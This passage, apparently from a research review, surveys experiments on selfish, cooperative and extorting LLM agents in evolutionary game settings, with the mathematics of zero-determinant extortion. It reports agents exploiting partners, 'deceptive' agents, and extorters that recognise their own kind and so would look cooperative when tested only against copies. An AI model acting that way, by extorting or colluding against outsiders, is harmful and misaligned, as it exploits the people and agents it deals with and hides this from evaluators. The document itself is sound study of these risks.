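In groups of 64, selfish assistants prevailed in every game and welfare collapsed. GPT's selfish strategies were the most common in two of the games, and Claude's narrowly led in the common-pool game. In groups of four, selfish assistants were a large majority only in the collective-risk game. These figures are averages over many runs, so any single run may have been more lopsided.

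Assistants told to be selfish do not always free-ride. When β was 4, 88% of users in the small common-pool groups had selfish assistants, yet welfare was 94. Nearly all of those assistants ran on Gemini, whose selfish strategies cooperated in the first round far more often than other models' selfish strategies and did well with one another in small groups.

Group size matters partly because a contributor gets back less of what it puts in when the group is large. If the public-goods pool is doubled and shared equally, a contributor recovers half of each unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Retaliation is also weaker in large groups. When one agent in a group of four stops contributing, each of the others sees a third less cooperation, which may be enough to make them stop too. In a group of 64, each of the others sees only 1/63 less.

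The researchers also suggested that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and that these groups outperform the rest. If half of all users have collective assistants, 31% of groups of four contain at least three of them. In groups of 64, only about one in 26,000 is at least three-quarters collective. But selfish agents are as likely as collective ones to be placed with many collective agents. Chance grouping can therefore favour the collective attitude only if an agent's own cooperation helps to keep the others cooperating, which is far more likely in a small group. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four evened out the luck and made little difference, so luck alone probably did not sustain the collective assistants.

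### Selection, mutation and the supplied attitudes

The experimenters supplied one selfish type for every collective one. If mutation favours neither attitude, half of the users would have selfish assistants on average even without selection. The actual shares of selfish assistants, in per cent, show how far selection moved the population from that baseline:

| Strength of selection | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
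|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| β = 0.25 | 47 | 74 | 39 | 77 | 76 | 64 |
| β = 1 | 60 | 81 | 46 | 90 | 91 | 80 |
| β = 4 | 82 | 76 | 88 | 96 | 97 | 94 |

In groups of 64, selection clearly favoured selfishness, and more strongly as β rose. Selection also favoured selfish assistants in the public-goods game with groups of four, but it had to be strong to make a large difference. The 60% at a β of 1 is not much more than the experimenters' choice of attitudes alone would have produced.

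Mutation probably explains most of the collective assistants that remained in large groups. In the public-goods game with a β of 4, selfish GPT assistants made up 86% of the population. Selfish Claude and selfish Gemini assistants made up 5% each and collective GPT assistants 3%, while collective Claude and Gemini assistants had almost disappeared. Nearly all the other assistants differed from the most common type in either model or attitude, but not both, as recent mutants would if a mutation usually changes only one of the two.

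Such minorities would disappear if mutation stopped, unlike the contributors and free-riders that evolutionary branching produces. The mixtures in groups of four might last without mutation, but only a run without it would show whether they do.

The experiment tested which of two supplied attitudes spreads, and its results depend on the wording. In the common-pool game, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those for words such as "altruistic". The list of competing models also matters. In the earlier version, which had six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "exploitative" attitude came out ahead in 298 of 300 runs with groups of 64, but a collective type came out ahead in all 100 runs of the common-pool game with small groups. After the researchers added GPT-5.4 Mini, its selfish strategies led in two of the three games, although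 the wording and the imitation rule had also changed.

### When each generation rewrites the advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an older experiment in which the instructions themselves evolved. Each population had 12 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy for the donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving for 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A donor could see how generous its partner had been in the previous round, and how generous that partner's partner had been before that, up to three steps back.

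In each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores and then wrote their own strategies. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose average resources clearly rose over the generations. One Claude agent's first strategy began by donating 40%, while a tenth-generation strategy began with 62% and gave much less to stingy partners. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs, and one opening donation fell from 20% to 6% between the first and last generations. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations became more cooperative and then crashed.

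Runs of the same model also ended very differently. Two of the five Claude populations failed to develop cooperation. Their first generations donated 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs to start above some threshold, as tit-for-tat players do. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold, but the random draw of the first 12 strategies could easily decide the outcome.

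When agents could also give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's, Claude populations grew richer and Gemini populations grew poorer. Gemini agents punished partners this way in 14% of encounters, while Claude agents did so in less than 0.1%.

These trends could arise without selection. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. If each new agent gives 2 percentage points less than its advisers, replacing half of the population lowers average donations by 1 point per generation, even if generous and stingy agents survive equally often. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out such a bias. But they found that in the best Claude run, the survivors were the more generous agents in six of ten generations, compared with two of ten for GPT-4o, so selection may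 also have contributed to the trends.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control without selection to separate the two causes. The agents were 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts and answered arithmetic questions. Wrong answers cost money in one market, and every token an agent produced cost money in another. New agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In the control, the software removed agents at random and rewrote random survivors' prompts.

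Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that punished errors, but it also rose from 38% to 67% in the control. The rise in the control could be chance, since there were only ten runs. It may also overstate the bias, because the control replaced two agents per round and the market only 0.74 on average. Still, it is about half as large as the rise in the market, so a study without such a control could attribute much more of the change to selection than selection caused. Selection clearly had an effect in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy fell to 10%. That market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully.

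GPT-4o became less cooperative under selection in the donor game, but this doesn't always happen. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on various networks while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, though its stability varied.

### Newer models in pairs

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Willis and colleagues with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each population had 12 agents running the same model, with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes. The agents all played one another for 1,000 rounds, and then a copy of one agent replaced a random agent. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied. There was no mutation, so the cycle always repeated until only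 one attitude was left.

Each model wrote strategies under three styles of prompt, which makes 12 combinations. This table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs per condition, as a range across those combinations. With noise, each action had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Starting population | Takeover rate if attitudes made no difference | Without noise | With noise |
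|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without noise, the aggressive attitude always did worse than chance, even when it started as the majority. Claude's payoffs under the plainest prompt show why, since cooperative agents earned more against both kinds of opponent. Against an aggressive agent, a cooperative agent earned 1.89 per round and an aggressive one earned 1.00. Against a cooperative agent, they earned 2.98 and 1.89, respectively. With noise and an aggressive majority, the aggressive attitude exceeded the 67% expected by chance in three of the 12 combinations (the paper counts two).

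A prompt asking each model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies was meant only to improve them, but in all four models it raised the earnings of aggressive agents relative to cooperative ones. For Claude, the aggressive attitude took over in 23% of the balanced, noiseless runs with this prompt, up from 2% without it.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does. But in the balanced, noiseless runs with the plainest prompt, the aggressive attitude took over 14% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% of the time for each of the other models. One of the other models was also from Google, so this comparison is better evidence of differences between models than between providers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does find, across a wider range of games, that a model's provider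 explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

The cooperative outcomes seem to conflict with the selfish ones among the 512 users. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the copying rule or the population size could explain the difference. The number of players in each game seems at least as important. An agent in a pair can withhold cooperation from only the defector, which is impossible in an anonymous group, as it was for the Gemma agents when they shared a resource.

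GPT-5.4 Mini's results fit this explanation. Its aggressive strategies cooperated at most 2.5% of the time under the plainest prompt and earned little more than 1 point per round, because their partners soon stopped cooperating. The same readiness to defect probably helped its selfish strategies in groups of 64, where other players could not single them out.

### One model or several

Vallinder and Hughes used one model per population, as did Zúñiga Bolívar, while the 512 users chose among three. The experiments therefore do not directly show how mixing models affects the results. But when the 512 users were in groups of 64 with a β of 1, at least three quarters of each model's users had selfish assistants in every game, so a population limited to any one of these models would probably have turned selfish too.

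Mixing models can cause failures that copies of one model avoid. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a collective-risk game without assigning the models any attitude. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone risks losing what they have kept. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents contributed almost exactly their fair share of 20 units each and always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Only 11 of 30 groups with one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached the target.

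Whether selection favours Qwen depends on how many other groups there are. Suppose a Qwen agent contributes 18 and five Gemini agents contribute 20 each, so the group misses the target by 2. If the chance of losing everything is 90%, the Qwen agent keeps 2.2 units on average and each Gemini agent keeps 2. In a population of six, everyone is in this group, so the Qwen agent has the highest expected payoff in the population.

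The same Qwen agent still earns 2.2 in a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, because its own group always fails. A Gemini agent shares a group with it only 5 times out of 29 and otherwise earns 20, so Gemini agents average 16.9. They now do much better than the Qwen agent, and users who copy success will drop Qwen.

Huynh and colleagues found this reversal when they applied the Fermi rule to the measured payoffs of five models. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model had been picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch came at a population of only seven or eight. The winner could change if selection was weak or one of the models was missing.

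A larger population thus helped cooperation, but larger groups undermined it among the 512 users. An operator who ranks agents only against their own teammates creates the conditions of the six-agent population, however many teams there are. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which prompts came to produce defection when selection acted on individual agents but continued to produce cooperation when it acted on groups. The robots' signals also stayed cooperative under group selection.

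Some models behave much the same whether they are mixed with other models or meet only copies of themselves. In the network experiments of *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time in mixed populations and always among its own copies.

A consistently cooperative model can help a mixed group while losing out itself. In a game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five agents gather apples, but someone has to clean a river. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning when the other four agents ran on different models, and the mixed team gathered more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. If users judged assistants only by the apples each gathered, they might drop Claude and lose the clean river their assistants depended on.

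## Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Agents that cooperate regardless of what others do, as Claude did when it kept cleaning the river, are easy for free-riders to exploit. In a repeated game between two agents, they are also ideal partners for an extorter, which cooperates just often enough that its partner benefits from cooperating, but keeps most of the gain for itself. An extorter earns very little against a copy of itself, so how long extortion lasts among identical agents depends on how often extorters meet and whether they recognise one another.

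### How one agent can fix the ratio between two scores

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a partner to accept an unfair share, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. A player that remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever its partner does. Press and Dyson called strategies that do this *zero-determinant strategies* because their proof sets a determinant (a number calculated from a matrix) to zero.

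With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, some of these strategies fix the partner's score at a chosen value between 1 and 3. An extorter enforces this relation instead:

extorter's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. Press and Dyson give an example with a factor of 3:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
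|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, offer a proof without determinants, which is easy to follow with these numbers. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Over a long game, the extorter's rate of cooperation is the same whether one counts from the first round or the second, so:

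v₁ + v₂ = (11/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ + (7/26)v₃

Multiplying by 26 and collecting the terms gives:

−4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃ = 0

The extorter's surplus over 1, minus three times its partner's, is 2 − 6 = −4 if both cooperate, −1 − 12 = −13 if only the extorter does, 4 + 3 = 7 if only the partner does, and 0 if both defect. These are the numbers in the equation, so the extorter's average surplus must be exactly three times its partner's, whatever strategy the partner uses.

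If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and earns 41/11 (about 3.73) per round. The partner earns 21/11 (about 1.91), the most any strategy can earn against the extorter. If the partner always defects, both end up earning 1 per round. A partner that cares only about its own score therefore does best by always cooperating.

A higher extortion factor raises the extorter's score slightly, up to a limit of 13/3, but pushes the cooperating partner's score towards 1, where the partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. Remembering more rounds doesn't help the partner. Press and Dyson think the partner's only way out is to refuse and hope that the extorter offers better terms. If the extorter cannot change its strategy, refusing only lowers the partner's score.

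### A balance at four extorters in nine

When two of these extorters meet, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's. That is possible only if both are zero, so they earn 1 each. (Once both have defected, neither cooperates again.) These are the payoffs in a population of extorters and unconditional cooperators:

| | Partner extorts | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent extorts | 1 | 3.73 |
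| Agent always cooperates | 1.91 | 3 |

As in the Hawk-Dove game, each type does better when it is rare. If e is the share of extorters:

extorter's payoff = e + (41/11)(1 − e)

cooperator's payoff = (21/11)e + 3(1 − e)

These are equal when 18e = 8, so the population settles at 4/9 extorters and 5/9 cooperators. Everyone then earns about 2.52, whereas everyone in a population of only cooperators would earn 3.

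Reciprocators cannot break up this mixture. Any agent that cooperates fully with the cooperators earns 3 from them, just as they do from each other, and no agent can earn more than 21/11 from an extorter. Tit-for-tat, for example, ends up in mutual defection with the extorters and averages only 2.11. (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund state that tit-for-tat can invade such a mixture. But it does no better than the cooperators against cooperators and worse against extorters, so it cannot.)

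Agents that exploit the cooperators more harshly threaten this mixture of extorters and cooperators. An extorter with a factor of 5 would earn 2.63 in it, and an unconditional defector would earn 4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 5 = 3.22. Under the replicator equation, if defectors start with 1% of the population, the cooperators die out, leaving roughly 70% defectors and 30% extorters, all earning 1. Among AI agents, a few users who told their agents never to cooperate could start this collapse.

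### The way back to cooperation

Defectors and extorters earn 1 from each other and from their own kind, so selection favours neither and their shares drift by chance. Tit-for-tat can spread from a very small share in a mix of the two, as it can among defectors alone, because over a long game extorters earn no more from tit-for-tat than defectors do.

More forgiving agents need the extorters' help. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied *generous strategies*, which reverse extortion. A generous agent keeps its own shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at a fixed multiple of its partner's. With a multiple of 2, it could cooperate with probabilities 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 after the four outcomes. The payoffs are then:

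| | Partner is generous | Partner extorts | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous agent earns | 3 | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| Extorter earns | 2.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector earns | 1.89 | 1 | 1 |

The generous agent loses every match against an extorter, earning 1.40 to the extorter's 2.20. But it earns more against an extorter than another extorter would, and more against another generous agent than an extorter earns against it, so it displaces extorters whatever the mix of the two. It cannot spread from small numbers among defectors alone, where it earns 0.78 while they earn 1. In a mix of defectors and extorters, a rare generous agent earns more than either once extorters exceed 5/14 of the population, or 36%. The 30% share of extorters left after the collapse would have to drift up only slightly to pass that threshold.

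Cooperation then decays in a similar way. Unconditional cooperators earn 3 among generous agents, the same as the generous agents, so their share of the population can grow by chance. Once it passes 36%, a defector earns more than 3 and defection returns. An extorter earns more than 3 only once that share passes 52%, so defectors usually invade first.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found this whole cycle in a model of all strategies that enforce a linear relation between the players' scores. Populations moved from defection to cooperation through extortion, and from cooperation back to defection through unconditional altruism. When they prevented extorters from appearing, average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation. This is surprising because extorters earn the lowest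 possible payoff from each other. The result depends partly on new strategies being close to existing ones. When mutation could produce any strategy in the model, populations escaped defection more easily.

The cycle preserves extortion in a different way from the 4/9 balance. Extorters keep coming back, but they make up a large share of the population only temporarily. An operator who finds few extorters in a single survey therefore can't conclude that selection has removed them for good.

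### Winning matches but losing the population

Several studies have found that extorters do not last in a large single population. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, simulated 1,024 agents, each playing eight random partners. They mainly tested a strategy that holds its partner's score at 2 against *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. The score-setting agents won these matches by 2.45 to 2, but win-stay, lose-shift agents earn 3 from each other. The score-setters died out whether they started with 40% or 60% of the population.

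Adami and Hintze also let strategies mutate, giving each probability a 1% chance of changing. Over about 500 generations, the score-setting strategy turned into an ordinary cooperative one, even though it would have beaten that strategy without mutation. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy no longer enforce any fixed relation between the players' scores, so the strategy has to compete against its own mutants. An extorting prompt that users keep editing might lose its precise ratio in the same way. The payoffs alone make extorters unstable, because a partner that gives in to an extorter always earns more than the 1 that extorters get from each other.

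Stewart and Plotkin's simulations started with extorters in populations of 100. Helping lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. On average across 1,000 populations, selection led to generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, large populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. These strategies were only moderately generous. With weak selection, a generous strategy resists every alternative in a population of N if its shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its partner's. This limit is 1.97 for 100 agents and approaches 2 as N grows.

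Extorters can persist in very small populations, where an extorter's lead over its partner has a larger effect on relative payoffs. Suppose one newcomer joins N − 1 extorters and earns a surplus of m from each. Each extorter earns χm from the newcomer and nothing from the other extorters, so its average surplus is χm/(N − 1). The newcomer does better only if N is greater than χ + 1. With a factor of 3, extorters can therefore resist a newcomer in populations of up to four. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, selection stopped favouring extortion once the population exceeded about ten. Ranking agents only within small teams could therefore favour extorters, as it favoured Qwen in the collective-risk game.

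### Extorters that recognise their own kind

The extorters' main weakness is that they treat their own kind like everyone else. Adami and Hintze considered tagged agents that cooperate with partners carrying the same tag and use a zero-determinant strategy against the rest. In their example with the score-setting strategy, tagged agents displaced defectors if the tagged agents made up more than 20% of the starting population. If the defectors could also recognise and cooperate with each other, the tagged agents needed more than 69%.

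Recognition also makes the factor-3 extorter much stronger, and the extorter now does best when common rather than when rare. It earns 3 against its own kind, so it beats unconditional cooperators at every mixture instead of settling at 4/9 of the population. It displaces the generous agents from the earlier example if it starts above one third of the population, and tit-for-tat if it starts above one half.

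If such extorters took over, they would all cooperate with each other and earn 3, so their extortion would affect only outsiders, such as people or agents of another design. A company that tested these agents only against copies of themselves would always see them cooperate.

A tag that identifies only the shared model would not protect the extorters, because copies prompted to defect would carry it too. The tag has to identify the strategy, but Adami and Hintze point out that other players can imitate it. They expect an arms race in which players who use tags to recognise their own strategy do not keep their advantage. Programs that read each other's code could check the strategy directly.

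Agents can also recognise each other by their moves if they remember enough of them. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies in pairs and used evolutionary algorithms to train several more. Some of the trained strategies developed a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves that identifies their own kind. The strategies with handshakes were the best at resisting invasion, while those trained to maximise their total payoff were the best invaders. Longer memory is therefore useful in a population, although it gives no advantage against a single partner that remembers only one round.

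### Two groups that change at different speeds

Extorters also avoid their deadlock if they never play each other, as when the game is between two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers. If all the sellers extort and the buyers adapt to them, the buyers learn to cooperate and each seller earns 3.73.

A seller would then earn 5 by defecting every time against a buyer that always cooperates. But if sellers switch to defection, buyers stop cooperating and both sides end up with 1, so extortion lasts only if the extorting group is slow to change. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, each reproducing according to its payoffs. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at the same rate, but when the symbionts evolved much faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average, which corresponds to an extortion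 factor above 9.

Biologists use the term *Red King effect* for cases where the side that adapts more slowly gains more from a relationship. It contrasts with arms races that reward faster adaptation. Press and Dyson simulated the extreme case, in which an extorter with an extortion factor of 5 never changed its strategy while its partner improved its own score in small steps. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extorter scored 3.94.

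Copies of a single model could be in this position if they have different roles. Suppose a company writes its sales agents' instructions once a year, while users adjust their purchasing agents' instructions after every bad week. The purchasing agents would learn to accept whatever terms the sales agents insist on. How fast each group adapts depends on how often people or software change its instructions, so an operator could reduce the imbalance by updating both groups equally often.

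### Partners that make extortion unprofitable

A partner can also reverse the pressure by being the one that does not change. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, describe *unbending* strategies, against which an extorter earns less the greedier it is. Generous strategies are among them. The following scores are for extorters that face either an unconditional cooperator or the generous agent with a multiple of 2:

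| Extortion factor | Extorter earns from a cooperator | Extorter earns from a generous agent | Generous agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extorter that tries out different factors learns to be greedy with the cooperator and fair with the generous agent. (Chen and Fu also list win-stay, lose-shift as unbending. With these payoffs it is not, because an extorter's score against it rises with the factor, from just over 2 towards 2.67. That is still below the 3 it could earn by being completely fair.)

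A generous agent that refuses to give in earns less by doing so until the extorter changes. Against an extorter that keeps its extortion factor at 3, it earns 1.40, while a cooperator would earn 1.91. If the extorter does adapt, all its later partners benefit, so agents that would have given in can free-ride on those that hold out.

Chen and Fu extend the analysis to a partner that can use any strategy based on the other player's last move. Against one class of unbending strategies, this partner earns most by always answering cooperation with cooperation, provided that the benefit of help is at least 1.618 times the cost. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies extorters, unconditional cooperators and unbending agents that interact with their neighbours. The long-run share of unbending agents barely changed as the extortion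 factor rose, and their presence made cooperation much more resilient.

People often refuse extortion too. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extorting strategies outscored each of their human partners, but generous strategies earned more overall. Participants gave up some of their own earnings to reduce the extorter's. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) points out that people in that experiment cooperated half as often with extorters as with generous players, and suggests that they may have had too little time to learn. In the longer experiment it reports, extortion earned more than generosity. People may therefore resist at first and give in later, in which case a short test would underestimate how much extortion earns.

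### Agents that learn to extort

Machine learning researchers have found something close to extortion in agents that learn. In *opponent shaping*, an agent tries to influence what its partner learns. Some methods calculate how the partner will update its strategy, which requires assumptions about its learning rule. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided this by training an agent over many of its partner's updates. The agent could then find out by trial and error how its behaviour changed the partner, and the best policy against a simple learner is to extort it.

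Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that two such agents can end up cooperating. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the game so far from one round to the next. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Both agents scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector gained 2 and its partner lost 1. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against random strategies with a one-round memory, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced.

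With both training methods that the researchers tried, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. A series of separate experiments suggests why:

1. Agents trained only against the random strategies learned to adapt within a game. They worked out how their partner played and switched to the best reply.
2. The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent still adapted during each game and could be led into cooperating on unfair terms.
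3. Two of the new extorters then played each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through training.

The third result is the opposite of what happens between Press and Dyson's extorters, which drive each other to mutual defection. A fixed extorter never responds to pressure, whereas these agents could both apply pressure and yield to it. With one training method, however, some pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues use "extortion" more loosely than Press and Dyson, to mean shaping a partner so as to take the larger share, and they do not show that the agents kept a fixed ratio between the scores.

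Weis and colleagues' agents defected if they trained only against each other, because they then had no reason to learn to adapt. They also defected if the researchers told them at the start of each game which kind of partner they faced, which removed the need to adapt during the game. Adami and Hintze's tagged agents cooperated when they recognized their own kind because they were programmed to, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents had to learn how to use the information. Telling copies that they are playing other copies may therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on how they developed their strategies.

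### Extortion among language-model agents

Language models also adapt to what they read during a conversation, which could make them vulnerable to extortion in the same way. Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to such models but did not test any. They cite *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) on the subject. It is unclear whether anyone has found extortion arising by itself in a population of language-model agents.

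Exploitation does occur in such populations. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, mixed language models with ten classic strategies in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Most tournaments began with two copies of each type, 24 agents in all, and went through five rounds of selection. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, and in one tournament they displaced all but one of their rivals. But this exploitation counts as extortion only if the ratio between the two players' surpluses is the same for every partner.

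Results from two earlier experiments do not fit that pattern. The deceptive Gemma agents earned a surplus 1.25 times that of neutral partners but only 0.93 times that of benevolent ones. They also earned a surplus of 0.45 from each other, where extorters would earn almost nothing. The random reversals in that game would blur a fixed ratio, but probably not this much. The aggressive Claude strategies in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment earned exactly 1.00 from each other, as extorters do, but they took no more than an equal share against cooperative strategies.

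Averages over many strategies could hide a few extorters. Willis and colleagues had language models write their strategies as programs, so a researcher could easily test for extortion directly by playing each program against hundreds of random partners and plotting its surplus against theirs. An extorter's points would all fall on a single line through the origin with a slope above 1.
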